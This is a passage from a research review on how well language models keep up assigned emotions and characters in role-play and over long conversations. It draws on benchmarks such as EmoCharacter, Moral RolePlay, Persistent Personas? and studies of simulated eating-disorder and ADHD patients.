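People also notice these changes in strength, at least for some emotions. In a study by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, 190 English speakers gave more than 7,000 ratings of text from a version of Llama 3 at eight strengths of vector injection. Moderate strengths made the target emotion clearer and left the text easy to understand. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, but only 0.042 for surprise. A strength that works for one emotion may therefore do very little for another.

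Someone who can only write prompts might do better to name a more specific emotion than to add an adverb such as "very". *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents with emotional users, splits anger into annoyance, frustration, argumentativeness, bitterness and exasperation. It combines each of its 22 emotions with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which gives 594 conditions. For each condition, GPT-4.1 wrote ten descriptions of how the user would communicate, and the simulated user receives one of these instead of the labels. Dana, for example, could be exasperated, cold, in a great hurry and sceptical of everything the agent tells her. This is much more informative than "very angry", but it also includes more details that the model could get wrong.

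### A one-line instruction to be emotional

The reply about a fluttering heart comes from a larger experiment in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, in which Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B replied to many Reddit-style messages under the same three system prompts. The emotional prompt is "You are very emotional", and the calm one is "You always remain calm and composed". The emotional prompt is much vaguer than a directive that names an emotion. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the emotion of each reply.

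The scoring compares the emotion of the reply with the emotion of the user's message. For anger, recall is the share of angry messages that received an angry reply, and precision is the share of angry replies that went to angry messages.

| Model and prompt | Anger: recall | Anger: precision | Sadness: recall | Sadness: precision | Neutral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, empty | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
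| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, calm | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, empty | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, emotional | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, calm | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The instruction to be emotional had a large effect, but mostly on sadness. Qwen3-4B answered 95% of sad messages with sadness, but about six in seven of its sad replies went to messages that weren't sad. It became even less likely to answer anger with anger. The study attributes the rarity of anger to a "professional" default tone that suppresses negative emotions. The precision figures show that about four in ten angry replies under the empty prompt answered messages not labeled angry, which doesn't support the study's claim that the models almost always expressed anger in response to an angry user.

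Low recall for anger isn't disobedience here, because "You are very emotional" doesn't name an emotion, and a person told to be emotional might also respond to a stranger's rant with sympathy. The result does suggest how a model may respond to an ambiguous directive. If Dana's prompt said only that she was upset, she might well sound sad.

The calm prompt changed little because both models were already fairly calm. A model assigned to play a debt collector who has to keep his temper could therefore score well even if the instruction had no effect, so such a test needs a comparison with the model's default tone.

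Larger and newer models also tend to be calm by default, though not all are. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and looked for signs of frustration. Google's Gemma wrote about struggling and taking deep breaths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced little more than an occasional "ugh" or a word in capitals, and GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical. None of the models had a role to play, so the test shows the default calm that an assigned emotion has to overcome but doesn't measure how hard that would be.

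### Television characters

Feng and colleagues tested seven models on *EmoCharacter*, whose dialogues come from the sitcom *Friends*. Human annotators had labelled each line with one of six emotions or as neutral. The single-turn dataset has 6,510 items. Each contains a line by one of the six main characters, somebody's answer, and the character's next line. The multi-turn dataset has 1,391 items from longer conversations between two people, averaging about seven lines.

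The model receives the dialogue and its emotion labels up to the character's last line, then writes that line and names its emotion. Even in the multi-turn dataset, the model writes only one line, and the earlier ones come from the script. If it makes Joey too cheerful in one item, the next item still uses the scripted dialogue. The dataset can test whether a model uses a longer history, but not whether the character's emotion drifts as the model writes successive replies.

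A model writes its output in order, so naming the emotion first may influence the line that follows. Feng and colleagues tried three settings: emotion first, emotion and line together, and line first. They report the setting with the best results for each model and role-playing method, which slightly inflates all the scores.

Three of the six metrics compare the named emotion with the one in the script. The lower bound is an F1 score that requires an exact match. The upper bound treats emotions as equal if they are both positive or both negative. Between them is the main score, emotional consistency, which gives partial credit for near misses. The credit depends on the distance d between two emotions on the scales of valence, arousal and dominance:

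credit = e^(−2d) ÷ (sum of e^(−2d) over all the wrong emotions)

With the study's coordinates, if Joey should be angry, a model gets 0.42 credit for disgust, 0.18 for fear, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for joy. A fourth metric shows where the main score falls between its two bounds. The fifth compares the character's shifts from one emotion to another in the script with those in the model's version, and the sixth checks whether the six characters differ from each other as much as they do in the script.

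Feng and colleagues ran each model without any information about the character and with two published methods of role-play prompting, RoleLLM and Chat-Haruhi. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, and two models made for role-play, Doubao-character and Westlake-7B. These are emotional consistency scores for some of them, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Dataset | No character | RoleLLM | Chat-Haruhi |
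|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single-turn | 0.484 | 0.422 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o | Multi-turn | 0.467 | 0.419 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3 70B | Single-turn | 0.427 | 0.356 | 0.417 |
| Doubao-character | Single-turn | 0.430 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| Westlake-7B | Single-turn | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.429 |

Every model matched the script's emotions less well when it was told which character it was playing. One reason may be that the models exaggerated the characters. With RoleLLM, GPT-4o made the six characters differ from each other far more than they do in the script, whereas it made them slightly too similar when it wasn't given a character. Nearly half of the dataset's lines are also neutral, which favours restrained replies.

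The exaggeration didn't extend to negative emotions. When GPT-3.5 played Joey, it mostly chose neutral, joy or surprise, and seldom anger, sadness, fear or disgust. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the model too positive, or that it may have followed its character description too closely, since such descriptions often stress a character's good points. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

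These scores don't measure whether the model follows an instruction to express an emotion, because it had to guess the emotion. In one extra condition, GPT-3.5 received the correct emotion before writing the line. Its lines became closer in meaning to the originals, with similarity rising from 0.230 to 0.289. Its emotional consistency was 1.000 in this condition, but only because the score uses the label the researchers supplied. Nobody checked whether the lines themselves expressed the emotion, so the score can't serve as a manipulation check.

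Examples of real dialogue helped more than a character description. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on part of the *Friends* data raised its score in role from 0.408 to as much as 0.499, above GPT-4o's 0.422. Adding one to three rounds of real dialogue to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by at most 0.04. The fine-tuned model was trained and tested on the same show, so the larger gain may not carry over to other roles, such as a customer with a broken washing machine.

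### Heroes, egoists and villains

Joey's missing anger could mean that models avoid unpleasant characters in general. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with Moral RolePlay, a set of 800 characters in 325 scenes from fiction. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort characters into four moral levels and annotate their traits. They then chose 200 characters from each level. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is an expert actor, then give it the character's profile and the scene.

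A model judge lists the places where the performance contradicts the character's traits and deducts 1 to 5 points for each. The final score is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the deductions, M is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with six turns and deductions of 3 and 2 points would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1, which is close to the average for a hero.

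| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The models were leading systems of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The largest drop in score, 0.43, was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains scored only 0.09 lower than egoists. The pattern was nearly the same when the prompt said "You are the character" instead of "You are playing the role". Letting models reason before they answered didn't improve scores for villains (2.57 with reasoning, 2.59 without).

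The gap between heroes and villains is 0.59, only slightly more than the penalty for one extra minor inconsistency and about the same as the bonus for speaking four more turns. The bonus compensates for the greater risk of errors in a long performance, but if villains tend to speak less, it could create part of the gap.

Negative traits had the highest average penalty, 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive traits. A longer, earlier version of *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists individual traits. The negative traits with the highest penalties for villains were "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52).

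Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training is the cause, because training models to be honest and helpful makes it harder for them to lie and scheme in character. As further evidence, they cite Claude models, which they describe as renowned for strong safety alignment. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena, a general chatbot leaderboard, but ranked fourteenth out of 18 at playing villains. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth on Arena but first at playing villains.

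Their figures fit this explanation only partly. "Loyal" has a penalty of 3.43 among moral paragons, about the same as "manipulative" among egoists (3.42). Among villains, the penalty for "loyal" is 3.74, higher than for any of the negative traits. Safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid loyalty. Each character has several traits, so the figure for loyal villains may reflect their other qualities, but the same applies to the figures for "deceitful" and "selfish".

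The comparison of companies is also weak, because Yi and colleagues didn't measure how much safety training each model had received. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 from heroes to villains, and Grok 4 Fast's fell by 0.72. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest scores for villains.

The most useful result for someone assigning anger comes from a scene between two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, in which Maeve originally tries to seduce her way into Erawan's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and threats, and lost points for replacing manipulation with rage. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting* and Detta Walker from *The Dark Tower*, both violent and irritable, are among the villains with the lowest penalties. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a model can play an openly angry character more easily than a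 deceitful one. Moral RolePlay scores fidelity to traits, so a low score for villains doesn't mean that models fail to sound angry.

### Is safety training the cause?

The gap between heroes and villains is a correlation, and the characters differ in much more than morality. A schemer, for example, has to say one thing while wanting another, which takes planning and subtext. Villains may also be harder to judge. If a cruel character uses charm to trap someone, a judge checking for cruelty could count the charm as a mistake.

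Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tried to rule out some of these explanations. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, in the same format and at similar length. Five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, played the characters in single-question interviews and in 18-turn scenes with three characters. Every model scored lower on immoral characters in both tests. In the scenes, the gap was 5.9 to 9.2 points, and the models' average scores ranged from about 22 to 40. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little consistent difference, so a model's prior knowledge of a character probably doesn't explain the gap.

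They then rewrote profiles to reverse the character's morality. Turning good characters bad lowered Qwen3-235B's score in the scenes by 22.2 points, but turning bad characters good raised it by only 3.5. If only morality had changed, the two effects should be similar in size. The drop is also far larger than the model's original gap of 8.4 points, so the rewriting itself may have made the characters harder to play.

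The most direct test compares two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The earlier version learned to follow instructions from example answers. The later one also went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that people or a judge preferred.

| Score in the scenes | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| All measures, moral characters | 19.70 | 25.42 |
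| All measures, immoral characters | 15.37 | 17.79 |
| Fidelity to the character, moral | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Fidelity to the character, immoral | 13.44 | 7.01 |

Across all measures together, more than half of the final gap existed before preference training. (Jun and colleagues give the earlier gap as 4.53, but their averages differ by 4.33.) On fidelity, which is closest to what Yi and colleagues measured, the gap was small and not statistically significant before preference training and grew to 9.66 afterwards. This is good evidence that preference training can make a model worse at playing immoral characters. But it comes from one model family, and preference training also teaches helpfulness and style, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Jun and colleagues say that the remaining gap may have other causes, such as the amount of conflict and harm in immoral profiles.

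They also tested whether their judge, GPT-4o, simply gives nicer characters higher scores. They compared a model's word predictions under the full profile with its predictions when the immoral parts were removed, then exaggerated the difference as the model wrote. This makes the character nastier, so a judge that favors niceness should give lower scores. Instead, the fidelity scores of immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B, while their story-quality scores barely changed. The judge evidently rewards at least some nastiness when the profile calls for it, although it could still misjudge subtler villains.

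An instruction to stay in character had much less effect. It raised Qwen3-8B's average for immoral characters from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowered its average for moral ones from 24.88 to 23.33. Neither study tested whether a similar instruction, such as "Stay angry in every reply," works for an emotion.

Jun and colleagues found that a character's goals and morals degraded most, while personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well. Dana has an unpleasant manner, but her goal of getting her money back is ordinary. She would probably count as flawed but good in Moral RolePlay, where models played such characters almost as well as heroes. A customer who falsely claims that a washing machine is broken to get a refund would be harder to play, even if both customers were equally angry. To find out whether training suppresses anger itself, a researcher could give the two versions of OLMo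 the same character and goal, and change only the assigned emotion.

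## Long conversations with a neutral partner

Long conversations with a neutral partner show how much a character changes without pressure. Most studies of these conversations assign a whole role or a set of symptoms instead of an emotion.

### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for 102 rounds of one user message and one reply each. The characters included Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the office manager Michael Scott. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in character even if asked directly whether it was an AI. Each model also had the same conversations without a character, which showed its default behaviour.

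The user's messages came from one of two fixed scripts. The role-directed script is an interview, with questions such as "What is a fear you've overcome?" The task-directed script uses requests real people have made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon, so the model has to be useful while staying in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran each script twice with the messages in a different order, so that no question always came late.

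A judge model scored every reply in these conversations from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, for style, and for avoiding slips such as mentioning that it is a language model. But the conversations contain few questions that test personality or safety, and generating a new 102-round conversation for every test question would take far too much computation. So the researchers generated each conversation once and added the test questions to copies cut off after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds.

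For example, the model playing Gaston receives the first 45 rounds of its own interview, followed by a question from a personality test. It then receives the same question after 90 rounds. The system prompt and the question are identical, so any difference in the answer comes from the 45 extra rounds. This is a strength of the method because the subject of an ordinary conversation changes, and a late reply may seem out of character only because the new subject gave the character little to react to.

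### The character gives way to the default

All three scores for the replies fell over the 102 rounds, and fell further in task-directed conversations. In the personality tests, the answers moved away from the character's reference profile and towards the answers the same model gave without a character. Answers about the character's life and expertise also got worse, about equally after both kinds of conversation. The conversations fit within the models' input limits. The longest came to about 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model used for it can take 262,000, so the instruction to be Gaston was still in its input.

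To check what replaced the character, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program that finds word combinations typical of one set of texts but not another. At the start, Gemini's replies as Gaston were marked by "magnificent" and by "Gaston" together with "fights", while its replies without a character were marked by phrases such as "As an AI". As the conversations went on, the Gaston patterns became rarer and the default patterns more common. After the full conversation, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the Gaston replies from the default ones. This doesn't mean that 41% of the character had gone, but it is good evidence that the models were returning to their default behaviour rather than just becoming erratic.

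The safety tests show the same pattern. Early in a conversation, models in character were more likely than the default to answer harmful requests, but the gap narrowed as the conversation got longer. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered in character when asked about causing pain, but refused outright after 102 rounds. If an assigned emotion fades in the same way, Dana would become courteous even though the agent had done nothing to earn it.

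Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The scores come from a judge model, which one of the researchers checked on 50 replies. The judge was within one point of the human score for 94% of them and matched it exactly for 64%. Small changes in the scores are therefore uncertain, but the general direction is the same on several quite different measures.

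Dana's conversation is closer to the role-directed version. The agent may ask for her order number and a delivery date, but the subject is still her washing machine, and the agent doesn't ask her for unrelated help, such as a shortbread recipe. A debt collector or a tutor has to do a job for the other party while keeping up a particular manner, so those roles are closer to the task-directed version, in which models lost more of the character.

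### Patients who are stable but too ill

Much shorter conversations can give the opposite impression. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had models play five real patients from published case reports. The reports include the patients' scores on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 6, but the researchers left these scores out of the prompts. The models described situations involving food and then filled in the questionnaire as the patient.

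Six models did this in up to 50 independent runs per condition, and the results hardly varied between runs. For five of them, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean score. In 30% of cases, a model gave the same answer to a questionnaire item in every run.

Five of the models also had nine-exchange conversations with a scripted interviewer, who asked about a Friday night with leftover pizza, a corporate lunch and the past week's meals. Between the third and the ninth exchange, the average score rose by 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.09 for GPT 5.4, 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT OSS's score fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. If anything, the simulated patients became slightly more ill rather than moving back towards the models' default.

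However, most of them were too ill from the start:

| Case | Real patient's score | Scores from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91 to 5.68 |
| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 4.86 to 5.97 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 4.52 to 5.76 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 3.98 to 5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08 to 5.37 |

On average, GPT OSS overstated severity by 0.70 points and Gemini by 1.81, with the other models in between. The models portrayed the most severe case about right but made the mildest far too severe. They gave nearly every patient extreme worries about weight and body shape, and only the answers about dieting rules varied much with the case. When four of the models played a healthy woman, they scored between 0.00 and 0.27, so they could portray someone without the illness. Haase and colleagues call the problem a "missing middle". Longer case descriptions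 didn't help, since the amount of detail in the prompt explained only 1% of the variation in scores.

The real scores come from one questionnaire per patient. People's answers vary somewhat between occasions, but not enough to explain errors this large and one-sided. An angry role could fail in the same way, for example if Dana stayed furious throughout when her directive specified mild irritation.

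The small rise over nine exchanges is also hard to interpret because the scores started high, and a patient who already scores close to the maximum of 6 can't score much higher. Gemini's score for weight concern went from 5.90 to 5.92, but its score for dietary restraint, which had more room to rise, went from 4.90 to 5.63.

Three models also rated the transcripts by filling in the same questionnaire from the patient's point of view, without seeing the patient's description. Their average score was 5.15, against 5.20 for the self-reports, so the exaggeration was in the conversations as well as in the questionnaires. But the raters agreed poorly about individual transcripts. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.14 and 0.43. One reason is that some raters gave consistently higher scores than others. Gemini's ratings, for example, were on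 average 0.43 points higher than GPT 5.4's.

The narrow range of scores is probably another reason. This measure compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between transcripts, and most transcripts scored about 5, so small disagreements have a large effect on it. The ratings are good enough to show that the patients were too ill on average, but they are weak evidence about small changes within a conversation.

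### Simulated ADHD, reported and observed

Two studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) show more clearly how a character can become less apparent in a transcript while its questionnaire scores stay the same. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues had seven models play adults with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms. The characters talked about a workday for 18 turns with a partner instructed to ask simple, open questions and offer no opinions. At three points the character filled in a questionnaire, and three models rated the conversation so far on the matching form for observers. The raters didn't know which symptoms the character was supposed to have. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

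| Character | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High symptoms | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | Self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low symptoms | Self-report | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Low symptoms | Observers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Observer scores for the high-symptom characters fell by a fifth between turns 6 and 18, although the characters' self-reports didn't fall. The drop varied widely by model, from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

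In this study the raters read everything up to the checkpoint, so the first six turns still influenced the score at turn 18. If the raters roughly averaged over the text, the last six turns alone were even less symptomatic than the text as a whole, which scored 14.0. But the raters may simply judge long texts differently from short ones. Their agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 single narratives, and their ratings agreed closely with the models' average (0.95), but they didn't rate any conversations.

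The follow-up avoids this problem by having the raters score every three turns separately. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had five models play students with ADHD. When the students described a school day in one text, those with high symptoms scored 30.2 on the self-report and 21.1 with the observers. The two measures differed by about nine points before any conversation began.

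The students then talked for nine turns with a friend, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, who listened and asked open questions. Between the first three turns and the last three, observer scores fell by 4.0 points for students with high symptoms and 2.8 points for those with moderate symptoms. Self-reports changed by less than half a point.

In another version, nine fixed prompts replaced the friend. They covered lectures, group work and homework, with follow-ups such as "What do you mean by that?" The observer scores for high and moderate symptoms fell by only 0.1. The researchers analysed the two versions separately and didn't test the difference between them, but each figure comes from about 300 conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.0 and 0.1.

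### Why a questionnaire can miss the change

When the model answers a questionnaire, the character's description is still in its input, as it was when Dana rated her own anger. The prompt for a high-symptom student includes the sentence "You frequently struggle to maintain attention", which nearly answers a question about attention. Answering is therefore just as easy after nine turns as after three.

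In conversation, the model has to bring up the symptoms itself. If the friend asks what happened at lunch, the student can describe a lunch with no fidgeting, interrupting or lost bag. Observers can score only what appears in the text. A high self-report score therefore shows that the model can produce the character when asked about it, while an observer's score measures how much of the character the other party sees. People with ADHD tend to rate some of their symptoms higher than other people rate them, so a gap between the two scores isn't necessarily a fault in the simulation, but a gap that widens during the conversation is a sign that something has changed.

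This leaves two possible reasons for the falling observer scores. The model may express less of the character on any given subject, or the conversation may have moved to subjects where the symptoms seldom come up. The results with fixed prompts seem to support the second reason, because the decline almost vanished when every stretch of the conversation concerned schoolwork. But these prompts may also have reminded the model of the symptoms. One is a question about whether the student has "any challenges in working with others", which invites a description of them. As Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out, higher scores in such a conversation don't prove that the simulation is more faithful.

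The test questions attached in *Persistent Personas?* cover the same subject early and late in the conversation. The characters still faded, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation, at least over 102 rounds.

A questionnaire score may not even show that the assignment had any effect. Models told only "You are a student" scored 18.2 on the ADHD self-report, almost the same as the 18.0 for students with assigned moderate symptoms. Observers gave the first group 4.4 and the second 16.6. Part of that difference comes from the task, because only the students with assigned symptoms were told to show how ADHD affected them. Dana's ratings of her own anger should therefore also be compared with the ratings the model gives when it has no assigned emotion.

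Self-reports can also be too low. For comparison, Haase and colleagues ran the eating-disorder questionnaire without assigning a character. GPT 5.4 scored 0 in 47 of 50 runs. It typically explained that it had no body, then wrote a "sample" account of eating that included guilt after overeating. The observers rated these accounts 1.9 out of 6 on average.

The mismatch also appears outside role-play. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly 25 models agreed with statements about themselves to how they behaved in scenarios based on those statements. A model that ranked high on a trait in the self-reports often didn't rank high on it in the scenarios.

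### Why some characters fade and others don't

*Persistent Personas?* found that characters faded over long conversations, while the simulated patients in the eating-disorder study stayed steady. These results are compatible because the two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

The most obvious difference is length, at 102 rounds against nine exchanges. But models can drift in short conversations too. The ADHD characters faded within nine turns, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Probably no number of turns is short enough to prevent drift in every model. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long programming sessions without an assigned role and measured how far they departed from their usual manner as assistants. Where the researchers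 tracked the onset closely, some models changed almost at once, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed over up to 1,500 steps.

The task matters at least as much. Every question to the simulated patients was about food, so each exchange called for the symptoms again, much like the fixed prompts about schoolwork. In *Persistent Personas?*, the tasks involving recipes and travel plans let the character's personality affect only the style of the answer. The subject of a conversation can also affect a model that has no assigned role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over many turns and found that they stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding but often moved away from it when discussing therapy or philosophy. Talking about someone's distress may therefore affect a model playing a calm debt collector differently from talking about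 payment dates, even if the debtor never pushes back.

The measures differ too. The finding that the patients were steady rests mainly on a questionnaire, and questionnaire scores also stayed flat in both ADHD studies. The observers' ratings of the patients were less uniform, rising along with the self-reports for Gemini and DeepSeek but falling for GPT 5.4 and GPT OSS. The personality tests in *Persistent Personas?* are also a kind of self-report, but the answers changed. One reason may be that the models answered in their own words and a judge scored the answers. Another may be that Gaston's description covers his conceit and charm but not his attitudes to the subjects in the test, whereas the ADHD prompts list many of the symptoms on the questionnaire.

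Finally, the clinical studies mostly used larger and newer models, and in *Persistent Personas?* the larger models held their characters better. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT 5.1 lost more of its ADHD symptoms than any other model in *Stable Personas*, including the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B.

A researcher who wants to measure the effect of pressure on Dana therefore can't take a figure for ordinary fading from any of these studies. The matched neutral conversation also has to stay on the topic of the washing machine. These results show that characters fade but don't establish why.

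### How much of this is emotion

Very little of this evidence is about emotion directly. *Persistent Personas?* includes tone as only one part of its style score, and the eating-disorder and ADHD questionnaires only touch on guilt or restlessness. These scores and the character's emotion could therefore change separately. For example, Gaston could stop mentioning his fights but stay just as pleased with himself, or a simulated patient could still describe her dieting rules in detail but no longer sound distressed. A fall in one of these scores is a reason to suspect that an assigned emotion would fade too, but it doesn't measure how fast.

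The nearest thing to an assigned emotion is in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) by Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, who told five models to be a happy or a sad person. The models answered a questionnaire, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about subjects such as their job, family and taste in music. GPT-4o then labelled the texts as happy or sad. To measure consistency, the researchers used normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they split evenly:

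entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) ÷ log(number of possible labels)

If nine out of ten texts by a sad character were sad and one was happy, the entropy would be 0.47. The five models averaged between 0.00 and 0.26 for the happy and sad characters, so the emotions they expressed were very consistent. The labels show that the sad characters mostly came across as sad, which entropy alone can't establish because it would also be 0 if they were always happy. This result is the more informative one because the models' default tone was already positive.

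Across all the kinds of character in the study, including occupations and political views, the models were less consistent in chat than in questionnaires, essays or posts. Adding a second reply to the chat made them slightly more consistent. GPT-4o labelled the two replies together, so the improvement may only mean that it had more text to judge from, not that the characters grew stronger with time. Two replies are also far too few to show whether sadness lasts.

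*SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long conversations between characters, comes closer to tracking emotion over time. Before each turn, it puts fixed questions to the character, outside the conversation, about its concerns, emotions and motivation. It then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures how far this has moved from the character's first answer:

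drift at turn t = cosine distance between the embeddings of answer t and the first answer

This gives a separate curve for emotion, which the other studies lack. But the answers are self-reports, so they may stay constant while the emotion in the conversation itself fades. The score also ignores the assigned emotion, so Dana would show almost no drift if she called herself cheerful every time.

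## Two models with assigned emotions in conversation and negotiation

If the shop's service agent is also a language model with an assigned mood, each model receives the other's messages as input, so Dana's anger and the agent's calm could affect each other. Fazzi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They first measured how well twelve models could express a mood to a neutral partner, then had the four best hold 20-round conversations between speakers with opposite moods.

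### Twelve models with a neutral partner

The twelve models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The largest, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the others have between 1.6 and 8 billion.

The system prompt tells the model that this is a role-playing exercise, gives the name, age, nationality and gender of both speakers, and ends with the emotional directive. The characters include Ana, a 17-year-old Spanish woman, and Jacob, a 27-year-old British man. The prompt can make Ana very unhappy but gives no reason for her mood, whereas Dana has a broken washing machine to refer back to.

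Fazzi and colleagues drew the moods at random, so that combinations of valence and arousal were about as common as in texts that people had rated. Each model wrote five replies in each of 50 conversations. The researchers then repeated the test with example lines in the target mood added to the prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between the assigned and measured moods for seven of the models.

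| Model | Valence, instruction only | Arousal, instruction only | Valence, with examples | Arousal, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Phi 3.5 3.8B | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

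Several models barely followed the directive even with nobody pushing back, so testing whether their emotions lasted would have had little point. Every model did better on valence than on arousal. Mistral had the highest valence correlations, but without examples it hardly distinguished a calm mood from an excited one. Some of the weakness on arousal may come from the scoring model. The examples clearly helped Gemma 2 but made no reliable difference across the twelve models.

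The replies also tended to be more pleasant and less excited than directed, so a furious character would start out too mild.

### Opposite moods for twenty rounds

For the longer conversations, Fazzi and colleagues used Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with the same model playing both speakers. They ran some conversations with randomly chosen moods, and ten for each pairing of strongly contrasting moods. The table shows the average difference between the two speakers in the first and last rounds, in points on the Self-Assessment Manikin, a standard scale for rating emotion.

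| Moods of the two speakers | Gap in | Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and excited; unpleasant and excited | Valence | 2.0 → 0.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.9 → 1.4 |
| Pleasant and excited; unpleasant and excited | Arousal | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Unpleasant and excited; neutral and calm | Valence | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 0.8 |
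| Unpleasant and excited; neutral and calm | Arousal | 1.8 → 0.1 | 1.9 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.7 → 0.1 |
| Pleasant and excited; neutral and calm | Valence | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Pleasant and excited; neutral and calm | Arousal | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.3 |

When a very happy speaker met a very unhappy one, the difference in valence almost disappeared with Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, but most of it remained with Mistral. Llama 3's speakers stayed well apart until near the end of the conversation, Gemma 2's had converged by the eighth round, and Llama 3.2's converged quickly.

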